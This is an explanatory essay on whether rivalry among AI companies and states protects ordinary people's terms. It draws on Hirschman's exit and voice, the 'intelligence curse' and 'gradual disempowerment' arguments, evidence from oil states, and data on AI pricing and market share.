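# Can competition among AI companies and states protect ordinary people?

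## The argument that rivals must treat people well

Advanced AI may give a few companies and states much more power than they have now, and less need for ordinary people's work. One hopeful response is that none of them can treat people very badly as long as several companies want users and several states want residents, skilled workers and supporters, because people would go to a rival. Economists and political theorists have long made the same argument about competition among shops, employers, schools and governments.

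Suppose a bookkeeper in Porto is choosing an AI assistant and also deciding whether to stay in Portugal or move to Canada. In both cases she is comparing terms, meaning what a company or state gives a person and what it asks in return, such as price, quality, privacy, public services, taxes and rights. Her present assistant costs 20 euros a month, and a rival sells an equally good one at the same price. Switching would mean exporting files, explaining her clients' accounts again and learning new habits, and she would pay 60 euros to avoid the bother. Spread over a year, that is five euros a month, so her present company can raise its price to about 25 euros, or let the service get worse by an equivalent amount, before she would do better to leave. This limit holds even if she never complains and nobody at the company cares about her.

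Let *u* be what her present terms are worth to her, *r* the worth of the best rival offer she can take up, and *c* her switching cost, which is the money, time, data and ties she loses by moving. She stays while *u* ≥ *r* − *c*, so her provider can push *u* down to *r* − *c* but no further without losing her. The gain a rival would make by having her keeps *r* up. Her value to a provider is everything she brings, such as money, work, data, votes or prestige, and a rival can afford to improve its offer until serving her costs as much as she brings.

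The same rule applies to countries, but the numbers are much larger. If she emigrates, she loses clients who need someone who knows Portuguese tax law, and she leaves her family behind. So Portugal's government could raise her taxes or neglect her hospital a good deal before Canada looked better. Canada's offer also adds nothing to *r* unless Canada lets her in, whereas an AI company takes almost anyone with a bank card.

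### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a company or a country for a rival. Voice means trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest or vote. Exit needs no coordination and reduces an organisation's income, but a company that loses a thousand subscribers may not know why they left. People who use voice can say exactly what is wrong, but doing so takes time and sometimes brings reprisals. And since everyone benefits from an improvement, including those who did nothing to win it, each person has a reason to leave the complaining to others.

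Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people with a provider when they could leave. In Hirschman's account, loyalty is useful because it keeps people there long enough to complain, and a complaint is more effective when the person making it might still leave.

The book grew out of the puzzle of why Nigeria's railways did not improve when lorries competed with them, even over long distances. Hirschman argued that the customers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had already switched to lorries, while public money covered the railways' losses. He saw something similar in schools. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the public school loses the people most likely to have forced it to improve, and its officials may even welcome the lack of complaints.

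This complicates the example of the bookkeeper and her assistant. If the best-informed customers leave as soon as the company weakens its privacy terms, it loses a little income but most of its competent critics. The bookkeeper never reads the terms, so she stays with the worse product. The same could happen in a country whose doctors and engineers emigrate instead of campaigning.

Exit does not always weaken voice, though. Hirschman returned to the question in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), after the East German regime fell. People had mostly experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives, but in 1989 mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations in the major cities worked together to bring the government down.

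Scott Gehlbach's game-theoretic paper, *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, ties exit and voice more closely still. In the model, leaving involves losses, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a better policy. Voice, meaning members' capacity to take part in setting policy, also takes resources, but it gives members a share of the surplus that comes from avoiding exit. Voice therefore depends on the threat of exit in this model, and people who cannot leave have no bargaining power.

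People can also protect themselves without leaving for a rival. Voters can remove a government without moving abroad, and people with nowhere else to go have a strong reason to organise. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) develops a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have few alternatives, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. Tweeting a complaint takes very little effort, so the study is weak evidence about whether people would organise if it required real sacrifice. Still, it is a reason not to measure people's protection only by the number of rivals.

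### Five premises

The argument that rivals must treat people well needs all of the following.

1. There are several independent rivals.
2. Each rival gains by having the person.
3. People can see and compare the terms on offer.
4. People can leave, and a rival will admit them, at a cost they can bear.
5. The rivals do not agree to stop bidding.

If all five conditions hold, no provider can keep a person on terms much worse than the best a rival would give her, and rivals have a reason to keep improving their offers until they gain almost nothing from having her. This protects her without depending on anyone's goodwill, but it doesn't entitle her to any particular terms. If rivals' offers get worse, her terms can get worse too.

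Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a weakness in any of them lowers the floor on how well people are treated. The number of real rivals, for example, may be smaller than it looks. If a dozen assistants all run on a model rented from one company, that company decides much of what any of them can offer. Among states, the London think tank Chatham House says the US and China are firmly in the lead in frontier AI, with most of the research, investment, computing power and talent. It thinks the race may become multipolar, with several independent centres of power and none able to dictate to the others. For now, many people expect other countries to keep relying on American or Chinese technology, which may leave those countries less free to offer their residents something different.

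How much rivals gain from having a person matters more than how many rivals there are, because nothing else can make up for the lack of that gain. Two companies that badly want a customer may serve her better than ten that gain little from her. If she costs every company more than she brings in, none will make her an offer, however many there are. Nigeria's railways show a milder form of this problem, since an organisation that gets its income from elsewhere can lose its users and keep operating.

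Customers can easily compare monthly prices, but most other terms are hard to compare. The bookkeeper knows what an assistant costs, but she cannot easily find out what the company does with her clients' figures or whether the assistant steers her towards products that earn the company a commission. Competition pushes companies to improve the terms that customers can see. It can also make the hidden terms worse, because a company that sells its users' data can use the proceeds to undercut a more careful rival on price.

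Hirschman later noted that his book had generally treated leaving as easy unless loyalty was present. That assumption fits a shopper changing brands of toothpaste but not an emigrant, and he went on to discuss cases in which leaving is hard for other reasons. People who will never leave can still benefit from those who would, because a company that sells one subscription at one price must please the customers who might leave and gives the rest the same deal. That protection disappears once the company can tell the two groups apart and saves its good offers for customers who are about to leave.

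Finally, the rivals have to keep bidding. Collusion is an agreement or tacit understanding among separate rivals not to compete on some matter. It can cover a single term while they compete hard on the rest. Sometimes the same result comes about without any understanding. Hirschman's book describes a few car makers who all build unsafe cars. Disappointed drivers switch companies, but each company gains about as many customers as it loses. Because sales hold steady, exit sends no signal and the cars stay unsafe. These drivers need voice, in the form of public campaigns or a law.

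### Two things called competition

So far competition has meant bidding for people. Rivals make offers, people choose among them, and a rival wins by offering something they want. But companies and states also compete for power or wealth by trying to outgrow, outspend or defeat one another, and people's preferences may then count for nothing. If people are useful in that contest as workers, soldiers or sources of data, their governments and employers have a reason to keep them healthy and trained. If they are a burden, a harsher rival can put the money that others spend on them into weapons or data centres.

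One company can be in both contests at once. When it offers a free basic assistant, it is competing for users. It may also be racing other companies to build the next model, and its free users take up chips it could use to build that model. If those users bring in money, data or investors' confidence, the race gives the company a reason to treat them better. But if they bring in less than the company would gain by using the chips elsewhere, a fiercer race makes their terms worse.

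In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a much older example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze made excellent weapons but was very scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, and power became centralised. Ironworking later let states arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry displaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. States were rivals before and after the change, but what ordinary people got from that rivalry depended on whether the winning army had a use for them.

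The example is enough to show that competing states do not necessarily have to look after their people. To conclude that they must, we also need a reason to think that looking after people helps a state to win, or that people can take their support elsewhere if the state doesn't look after them. The example does not prove that military technology settles how states treat people, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions have a great deal of inertia.

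### Why AI raises the question

For most people that reason has been their work. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, employers who need skilled staff have to pay them well, because the staff can join another company or start their own. Rulers have to give some weight to what citizens want, because they need citizens for the economy and the army. Companies also need people as customers, and many customers spend money they earned by working. If AI systems come to do most of that work more cheaply, people will become less valuable to employers, and soon after to sellers and tax collectors. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people "the intelligence curse". Jan Kulveit and co-authors use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a wider, step-by-step loss of people's influence.

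The bookkeeper's position could weaken without a merger or cartel, because her work is an obvious candidate for automation. Even if the AI companies remained separate and Portugal and Canada both remained open, fewer of them might have a reason to want her.

People who think about advanced AI disagree about how reassuring it is to have rivals. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on secure AI and neurotechnology, stresses the benefits. Its essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a single organisation controlling the most capable systems might lock in its own values, stagnate, attract ruthless people to its top posts, or provoke rival powers into striking first. The essay concedes that having many rivals is dangerous too, because biological and cyber weapons could spread and each party's self-interest could leave all of them worse off. It concludes only that multipolar futures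 deserve more study, and does not claim to show that they are better or likelier. Most of its reasons concern the abuse of unchecked power. They are good reasons to want rivals, but they do not establish what those rivals would offer a particular user or resident.

Drago and Laine also fear a single dominant actor, because nobody would have any recourse if it turned corrupt, and they expect several centres of power to persist. They are still pessimistic about ordinary people's prospects. A person can consistently want many rivals and doubt that rivalry protects people.

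Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, doubts that people can leave. She wrote in September 2026 that people who live inside the big AI companies' systems have "no exit and no voice". The same company trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and rewrites the rules of access when it likes. By her account, a person who switches to a competitor loses the months of conversation and correction that made the assistant useful to them. She wants people to have a right to take that history with them, as they take a phone number from one network to another, and she regards that right as the difference between a citizen and a subject. She does not think that laptops able to run large models at home will solve the problem by themselves, because the agent on the laptop may still work under permissions that its vendor wrote and can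 revise.

Stanger also opposes relying on a single provider. She proposes a highly multipolar design, a federation of small AI systems controlled by libraries and other local bodies. But she disputes that a few large companies, each holding its users' history, already give people a choice. Taken literally, "no exit" is too strong, since anyone can close one account and open another. How much they lose by switching depends on what the old assistant holds, and a bookkeeper with two years of client work stored in it would probably lose more than someone who asks for recipes.

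## What makes a person worth competing for

Rivals stop bidding for a person once serving her costs as much as she brings in, so the amount she brings in limits how well competition can protect her. Suppose the bookkeeper is worth *v* to any provider, she loses *m* by moving, and each unit a provider spends on her is worth one unit to her. Let *v* be 12 and *m* be 4. A rival that offers her 10 would keep 2, so another can offer 11 and still keep 1, and the bidding continues up to 12. Moving would then leave her with 8, so her present provider has to give her at least *v* − *m*, which is 8, and can keep the other 4.

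If automation cuts *v* to 3, the best rival offer also falls to 3. Moving still costs 4, so she would be better off staying with a provider that gave her nothing. More rivals wouldn't help, because each would stop bidding at 3. Making it easier to leave would help a little. A law that halved *m* would raise her floor from 8 to 10 when *v* is 12, and from 0 to 1 when *v* is 3. Even if moving cost nothing, she could not count on more than *v*.

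The model assumes the argument's other premises: new rivals can enter until nobody profits by offering her less than she brings, everyone knows what she brings and what each offer contains, nobody colludes, and rivals will admit her. If any of these fails, her floor may be lower than *v* − *m*. A rival might raise *v* by finding a better use for her, but it will look for one only if it can keep some of the gain. Otherwise, competition only divides the value she already brings.

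The assumption that a unit spent on her is worth only one unit to her may be too pessimistic. If AI makes goods and services cheap, a unit of spending might do her five units of good. Her floor would then be 5*v* − *m*. When *v* is 3, that is 11, which is more than the 8 she could count on before automation. So people could become worth far less to companies and states and still live well, provided that the prices of the things they need fall faster than their value does.

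### Why the value might fall

The intelligence curse concerns the taxes and profits people generate. Drago and Laine treat people's influence over who holds power, through voting or threatening to revolt, as a separate reason to look after them. Today, a government that wants more income has reason to make its people more productive by paying for schools, roads and reliable courts. Once AI does the work, that spending no longer brings in income. Parents may still want human teachers, but somebody has to fund the school, and a government has less reason to do so if it expects the pupils will never pay much tax.

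Drago and Laine judge whether this is happening by looking at where a state's income comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If other states came to rely on AI profits in a similar way, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, staff the ministries and carry the guns.

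Drago and Laine argue that companies might not need ordinary people even as customers, because an economy produces whatever the people and organisations with money want. Companies could sell one another land, energy, chips and robots, states could pursue territory, and a few very rich people could spend their fortunes on Mars or on their own security.

The comparison with oil has a weak point. Oil states can live on rents, meaning income well above the cost of production, because nobody can copy an oilfield. AI companies have rivals who keep releasing cheaper or better models. If competition removes their profits, the gains will go to whoever buys AI or owns something scarce that it needs, such as land or electricity, and governments will have to tax those gains there instead. Competition would then change who collects the rents without giving anyone a reason to employ more bookkeepers.

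*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument with more attention to how states work. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also restrain institutions because institutions cannot run without them, and this second influence is easy to miss because nobody has seen it absent. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in attributing much of the growth of responsive government to the state's need for taxpayers and soldiers. They think autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

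Their chapter on the state covers taxes, force and law. If AI systems produce most taxable income, the state no longer depends on a skilled population for revenue. Governments now have to avoid enraging the families of their soldiers and police, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and automated surveillance could help governments break up protests before they grow large enough to matter. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems come to draft and interpret it, people may be unable to follow the rules they live under without an AI's help.

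The paper distinguishes a milder outcome from a harsher one. In the milder one, people may be richer than today, but their share of income and their say in decisions shrink. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. In the model, *v* falls in both cases, but a unit of spending buys people less only in the harsher one. Both this argument and Drago and Laine's are based on reasoning about incentives in a situation that no country has been in.

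### How far wages would fall

The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled a case in which wages hold up surprisingly well. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, each with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. In his model, computers can eventually do all the bottleneck work economically, although people may do some of it alongside them.

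A worker is then worth the computing power she saves. If the computing needed to do the bookkeeper's work for a day costs 50 euros, an employer will pay her at most about 50 euros a day. She still earns something, because computing power isn't free. But the economy now grows with the supply of computing power and her pay does not, so labour's share of all income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains still have far more computing power than the machines, but he estimates that computing could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

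He also argues that total wages would end up no lower than before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved into a zone without AI and worked as they did before it, they would produce as much there as they used to earn. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximize output, so moving them cannot increase it. They must therefore have been earning at least their old wages outside the zone.

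The proof depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. People in the zone also need land and energy, and if they have to bid against data centres for them, they may not be able to live as they did before. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and he argues that combined wages and returns to land would still rise. But a bookkeeper who rents her flat would not receive the returns to land. The result also applies only to the total, so people in some trades can do much worse. Restrepo finds that if progress in software sets the pace of automation, people's pay drops suddenly when AI takes over the last task their skills were good for. He discloses that he has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since May 2025.

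A country that would gain 500 euros a year by letting someone in has a reason to do so, however small a share of its income that is. The absolute amount therefore matters to a person who may want to leave her own country. The power of a strike depends instead on the share of income that the strikers' work produces. Restrepo says that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes nobody would miss us. Even on his fairly hopeful account of pay, people would lose most of the power that comes from refusing to work.

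### Income that does not come from work

People also bring money that they did not earn by working. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that if human work becomes worthless, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could multiply so easily that their pay might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, people would still have money that companies want.

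Davidson grants that only "a small fraction" of people would own the capital, and that his argument points towards a heavy concentration of economic power. He is disputing the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, and a few human owners are enough for that argument. But for someone wondering whether companies will still want her as a customer, it matters a great deal whether she is one of those owners. The bookkeeper may have a pension and some savings, but many people have neither.

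Commenters on Davidson's essay raised doubts about the owners too. Kulveit pointed out that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state. Davidson answered that everyone's income already depends on the state. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, said that a pensioner who loses her pension might starve, while someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't. Davidson's answer doesn't remove that difference. The same commenter noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Stock-market listings would fix that only for people with money to invest.

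Transfers from the state could give everyone else money that companies would compete for, but something other than competition has to make the state pay them. Say the Portuguese government pays the bookkeeper 10 a month. Companies will compete for that 10 as eagerly as if she had earned it. But the government may get only 2 back in sales tax, so having her as a resident costs it 8, and Canada's government has no financial reason to outbid Portugal for her. The companies whose taxes fund the transfer each want her custom, but together they would be better off keeping the 10 than earning it back by supplying her with goods.

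Finding the money is the easier part. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which companies bill by the token, a small chunk of text. At a 10 per cent rate, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar of tokens it bills. The tax would fall on final users and go to the country where they are, so even a country with no AI companies could collect it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose every incentive to do so. If they are right that governments could lose that incentive, the urgency makes sense, because a tax, however well designed, doesn't give a government a reason to spend the proceeds on people it doesn't need.

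As a partial solution, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI once, give everyone a stake in the market, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income without having to ask for it each year. A later government could still confiscate the stakes, but taking away something people own is usually harder than failing to renew a benefit.

### Data, votes, soldiers and goodwill

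People without a job or capital may still have attention and data to offer. Advertisers pay for attention because it leads to purchases, so the attention of people with no money is worth little to them. A political campaign will pay for it only if those people vote. Training data is more promising, since a company might want a record of how a skilled mechanic works whatever the mechanic's income. The company may pay well for a while, but once it has enough recordings, it doesn't need the next mechanic.

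A vote keeps its value when the voter loses her job. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners turn out to vote. Pensioners once worked, and most workers expect to grow old, so this doesn't prove that an electorate would be as generous to people who will never work. But if most voters came to live on transfers, they could vote for those transfers themselves without relying on other people's generosity.

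The vote is a reason to doubt the prediction that people without work will live on charity, because a democratic state can tax companies whether or not they want to give. Officials and soldiers can now sometimes ignore their instructions. AI systems that reliably obeyed the law could make this harder, which would strengthen whoever has formal authority. Owners of capital also rely on formal authority, since shares are worthless unless courts and police enforce the owners' rights.

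Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal authority will continue to confer real power. They expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and the public finds the results increasingly hard to follow. In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of the British king, who has little say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. Someone else objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Voters might also notice and resist an attempt to take away their power, but the state would no longer need their labour or their sons in the army. The vote gives people leverage now, but only while the winner of an election actually controls the police and the tax office.

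Rulers used to need ordinary people as soldiers, whether or not those people had rights. This was true long before most people could vote, and it helped them win the vote. Automation could remove that need fairly directly. As long as an army needs even a few thousand people to operate it, those people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But they could also be a small, well-paid group with little in common with everyone else.

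Prestige will protect some people. Governments like to have champion athletes and famous scientists, and audiences may keep preferring human musicians. Restrepo thinks hospitality and live performance could remain human work for a long time, but he attributes this to low wages. So many workers would be available for these jobs that wages would be too low to make automation worthwhile.

Finally, rulers may simply care about people. Drago and Laine accept that modern states treat their people better partly because moral ideas changed and partly because rich societies can afford to. AI could make providing for people much cheaper. Davidson thinks that keeping everyone now living alive would cost very little in a world made rich by AI, so rulers who cared only slightly might still provide for everybody. This is the only protection on the list that doesn't require people to be useful or powerful,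 but it gives them no recourse if a ruler's successor feels differently. Rivalry with harsher states might also make it harder for rulers to be generous.

### The evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this, since some governments have had large incomes that depend little on their people's work. Researchers disagree about the results. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries' histories back to 1800 and argued that oil had not generally kept them from becoming democracies. Critics who reanalyzed the same data with the same models agreed for the period up to the 1970s, but found that oil markedly hindered democratization from about 1980. They attributed the change to governments taking over income that foreign oil companies had previously kept. Some of the wider dispute is about definitions, because keeping an autocracy from becoming a democracy is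 different from helping any kind of government last. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since a badly run country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries.

If the critics are right about the timing, the harm began when governments started receiving the money, which fits the intelligence curse well. But countries that were already fairly democratic seem to have fared better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 paper by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that these countries did not.

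Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund held over 1.7 trillion dollars when Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025, or more than 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, warns against expecting other countries to copy Norway's success. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and a critical press, before anyone found the oil. Its example also doesn't show what a democracy does when it no longer needs its people to work. If oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, most of the rest has to come from the ordinary economy, so the government still needs Norwegians to work.

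Autocracies differ enormously in how much they do for their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor when their rulers of the next four decades took power, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its fall in child deaths.

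Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of subversion. They expect an oil regime to enrich a small elite and neglect everyone else unless it faces such a threat, in which case it uses welfare to win over the population. Oman's rulers faced one in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were fighting a left-wing rebellion. Eibl and Hertog also test the idea worldwide, partly by comparing threatened states with a weighted mix of similar states that faced no such threat. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while a small share can set it off, and that direct payments to people prevent it most effectively.

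So Oman's people got hospitals because they could revolt, even though they weren't worth much as taxpayers. Drago and Laine don't think this would work against a state with advanced AI, because the incentive to neglect people would remain, a regime that had bought peace could go back to repression, and a government with good enough surveillance and drones would have no revolt to fear. The last point is the most serious, because fear of revolt is what made Oman's rulers generous. Even without AI, the bargain has to be maintained. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) reports survey experiments in Qatar, carried out while Gulf governments were trying to reduce their deficits. Asked to choose between forms of subsidy and state spending, Qataris gave a clear order of priorities, which would help a government decide what it can safely cut.

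The Gulf states' treatment of migrants suggests that their generosity depends on citizenship rather than work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are the great majority of residents and do most of the work in private companies. Citizens get subsidies, public services and often government jobs, while a migrant builder gets a wage. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, migrants have traditionally needed an employer's backing to stay in the country and often an employer's permission to change jobs. Governments in the region have loosened these rules to differing degrees, but nearly all migrants still cannot get citizenship.

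The builder may well add more to the economy than a Qatari citizen with an undemanding ministry job. He gets worse terms because changing employers has been difficult, wages at home are low, and he has no claim on the state. His work protects him a little, since employers have to offer more than he could earn at home, but they can let his permit lapse when the building is finished. Most citizens of richer countries are now protected both by their usefulness, like the builder, and by their standing as citizens, like the Qatari. Automation directly threatens the first protection. Whether they keep the second depends on how secure their votes and property are by the time their work is no longer needed.

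## AI companies competing for users

AI companies want ordinary users enough to serve most of them for free. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is 8.5 per cent of its weekly users according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion people a week use it without paying. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, so its investors are covering much of the cost of serving those who don't pay. How the investors expect to earn that money back affects what the company offers each kind of customer.

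### What each customer brings in

Every question a free user asks takes computing power that the company pays for. In return, she may later subscribe, look at advertisements, supply conversations for training the next model, and add to the user count that the company shows investors. She can do all of that without the best model, so the company has a reason to give her one that is cheap to run and just good enough to keep her from trying a rival. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect something similar with AI agents, which are assistants that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Companies can attract users with cheap basic agents and charge more for agents that plan better, are more reliable and can use more tools. Most people would then have an agent, but people with more money would have the ones that do the most valuable work.

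With a flat subscription, a user pays the same however many questions she asks, while the company's costs rise with every question. The company wants her to feel that the subscription is worth keeping, but it also has reason to cap heavy use and send easy questions to a cheaper model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects flat subscriptions to disappear as companies charge by use. The company would then have no reason to limit anyone's use, but a bookkeeper, for example, would have her highest bills in the weeks before a tax deadline, when she most needs the help.

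ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By early December, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. That is roughly three dollars a year for each of the billion or so people who don't pay, so one subscriber on a $20-a-month plan brings in about as much as eighty free users. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to improve the free service, keep people using it longer, and find out what they are about to buy.

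A business that pays by use can compare two assistants on the same thousand invoices, and it has someone to read the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train models on business customers' data by default. An ordinary user who wants the same protection has to find and change a setting, even if she is using the same model. That difference is hard to explain except by bargaining power.

### Falling prices and free offers

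Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using a model that scored about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of general knowledge. The price fell by a factor of about 280, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI looked at several tests in March 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

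Better chips and methods account for some of this, and a monopoly would have had them too, but it could have kept more of the savings. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then won back momentum partly through "aggressive price cuts". In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. PYMNTS describes Terra as a model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry. The bookkeeper may pay less as a customer but then lose clients who use Terra to do her job.

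People disagree about how much cheaper AI has become, because customers want finished tasks and companies charge for tokens. Newer models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and agents take many steps. The Morningstar analyst says that customers are using more tokens per task, and Sharp and colleagues point out that more capable models usually charge more per token as well. If the price of a token falls by 90 per cent and a job takes twenty times as many tokens, the bill doubles. That doesn't necessarily make the customer worse off, since she may be getting a reconciled set of accounts instead of a paragraph of advice. But the price of matching last year's quality is a poor guide to what she will spend. For someone on a free plan, the higher cost means a tighter limit on use.

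Companies competed hardest for users in India. In July 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, gave customers of the mobile network Airtel a free year of its paid service. At the end of October Google offered customers of Jio, a rival network, 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan. Days later OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan that had cost 399 rupees a month. By May 2026 ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India and Gemini had 229 million, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*.

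These offers were worth far more than most Indian users were paying at the time. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026) reports that Asia leads the world in AI app downloads but trails North America and Europe in spending on them. The companies made the offers to build habits that might bring in money later. The first of OpenAI's free years were due to run out in November 2026, and a user who relies on the assistant by then is in a weaker position than she was when three companies were competing to sign her up.

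How evenly users are spread among AI assistants depends on the measure. Sensor Tower counts everyone who uses an assistant at least once in a month. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Apptopia for people in the US who use the assistants' mobile apps on a given day. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* gives Similarweb's figures for website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers sessions on websites and apps together.

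| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, 25 markets | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Business Standard |
| Daily US mobile users | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.1% | – | Kantrowitz |
| Website visits | February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% | The Decoder |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – | EconoTimes |

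ChatGPT's share of monthly users was 65.3 per cent in December 2024, so its rivals have gained a lot of ground since then. The market looks much less competitive when measured by sessions. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap, but somebody who opens ChatGPT twenty times a month and Gemini once also counts as one user of each, while adding twenty sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Many people seem to have tried a rival but still mostly use ChatGPT. Kantrowitz reports that 20 per cent of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5 per cent two years earlier. These people can switch more easily than the other 80 per cent because they already know a rival.

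People get much more value from AI assistants than they pay for, a difference economists call consumer surplus. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024. Answers to such questions are rough. People were also imagining life without any generative AI, so the estimate measures the value of the technology but not how much of that value they would have lost under a monopoly.

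In the 1880s, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the US under Western Union, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, uses this comparison to show what monopoly costs users, and credits Europe's more competitive market for the lower price. But Britain had nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, and the English rate was the Post Office's. Although Western Union's customers did get a bad deal, English customers got a better one from a state monopoly that answered to Parliament, which is a point in favour of voice.

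### When users pushed back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had grown attached to one of them, GPT-4o, which was warmer and more talkative, and they protested online. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back, but free users did not regain access. He later promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it again.

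The concession lasted six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure was a share of all users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o, and it still amounted to several hundred thousand people. They complained again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

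Later that February, ChatGPT users had a political reason to leave. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then made its own agreement with the department. Sensor Tower recorded what ETV Bharat calls a significant spike in people uninstalling ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the contract, but within days Altman said the company would add wording to it against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

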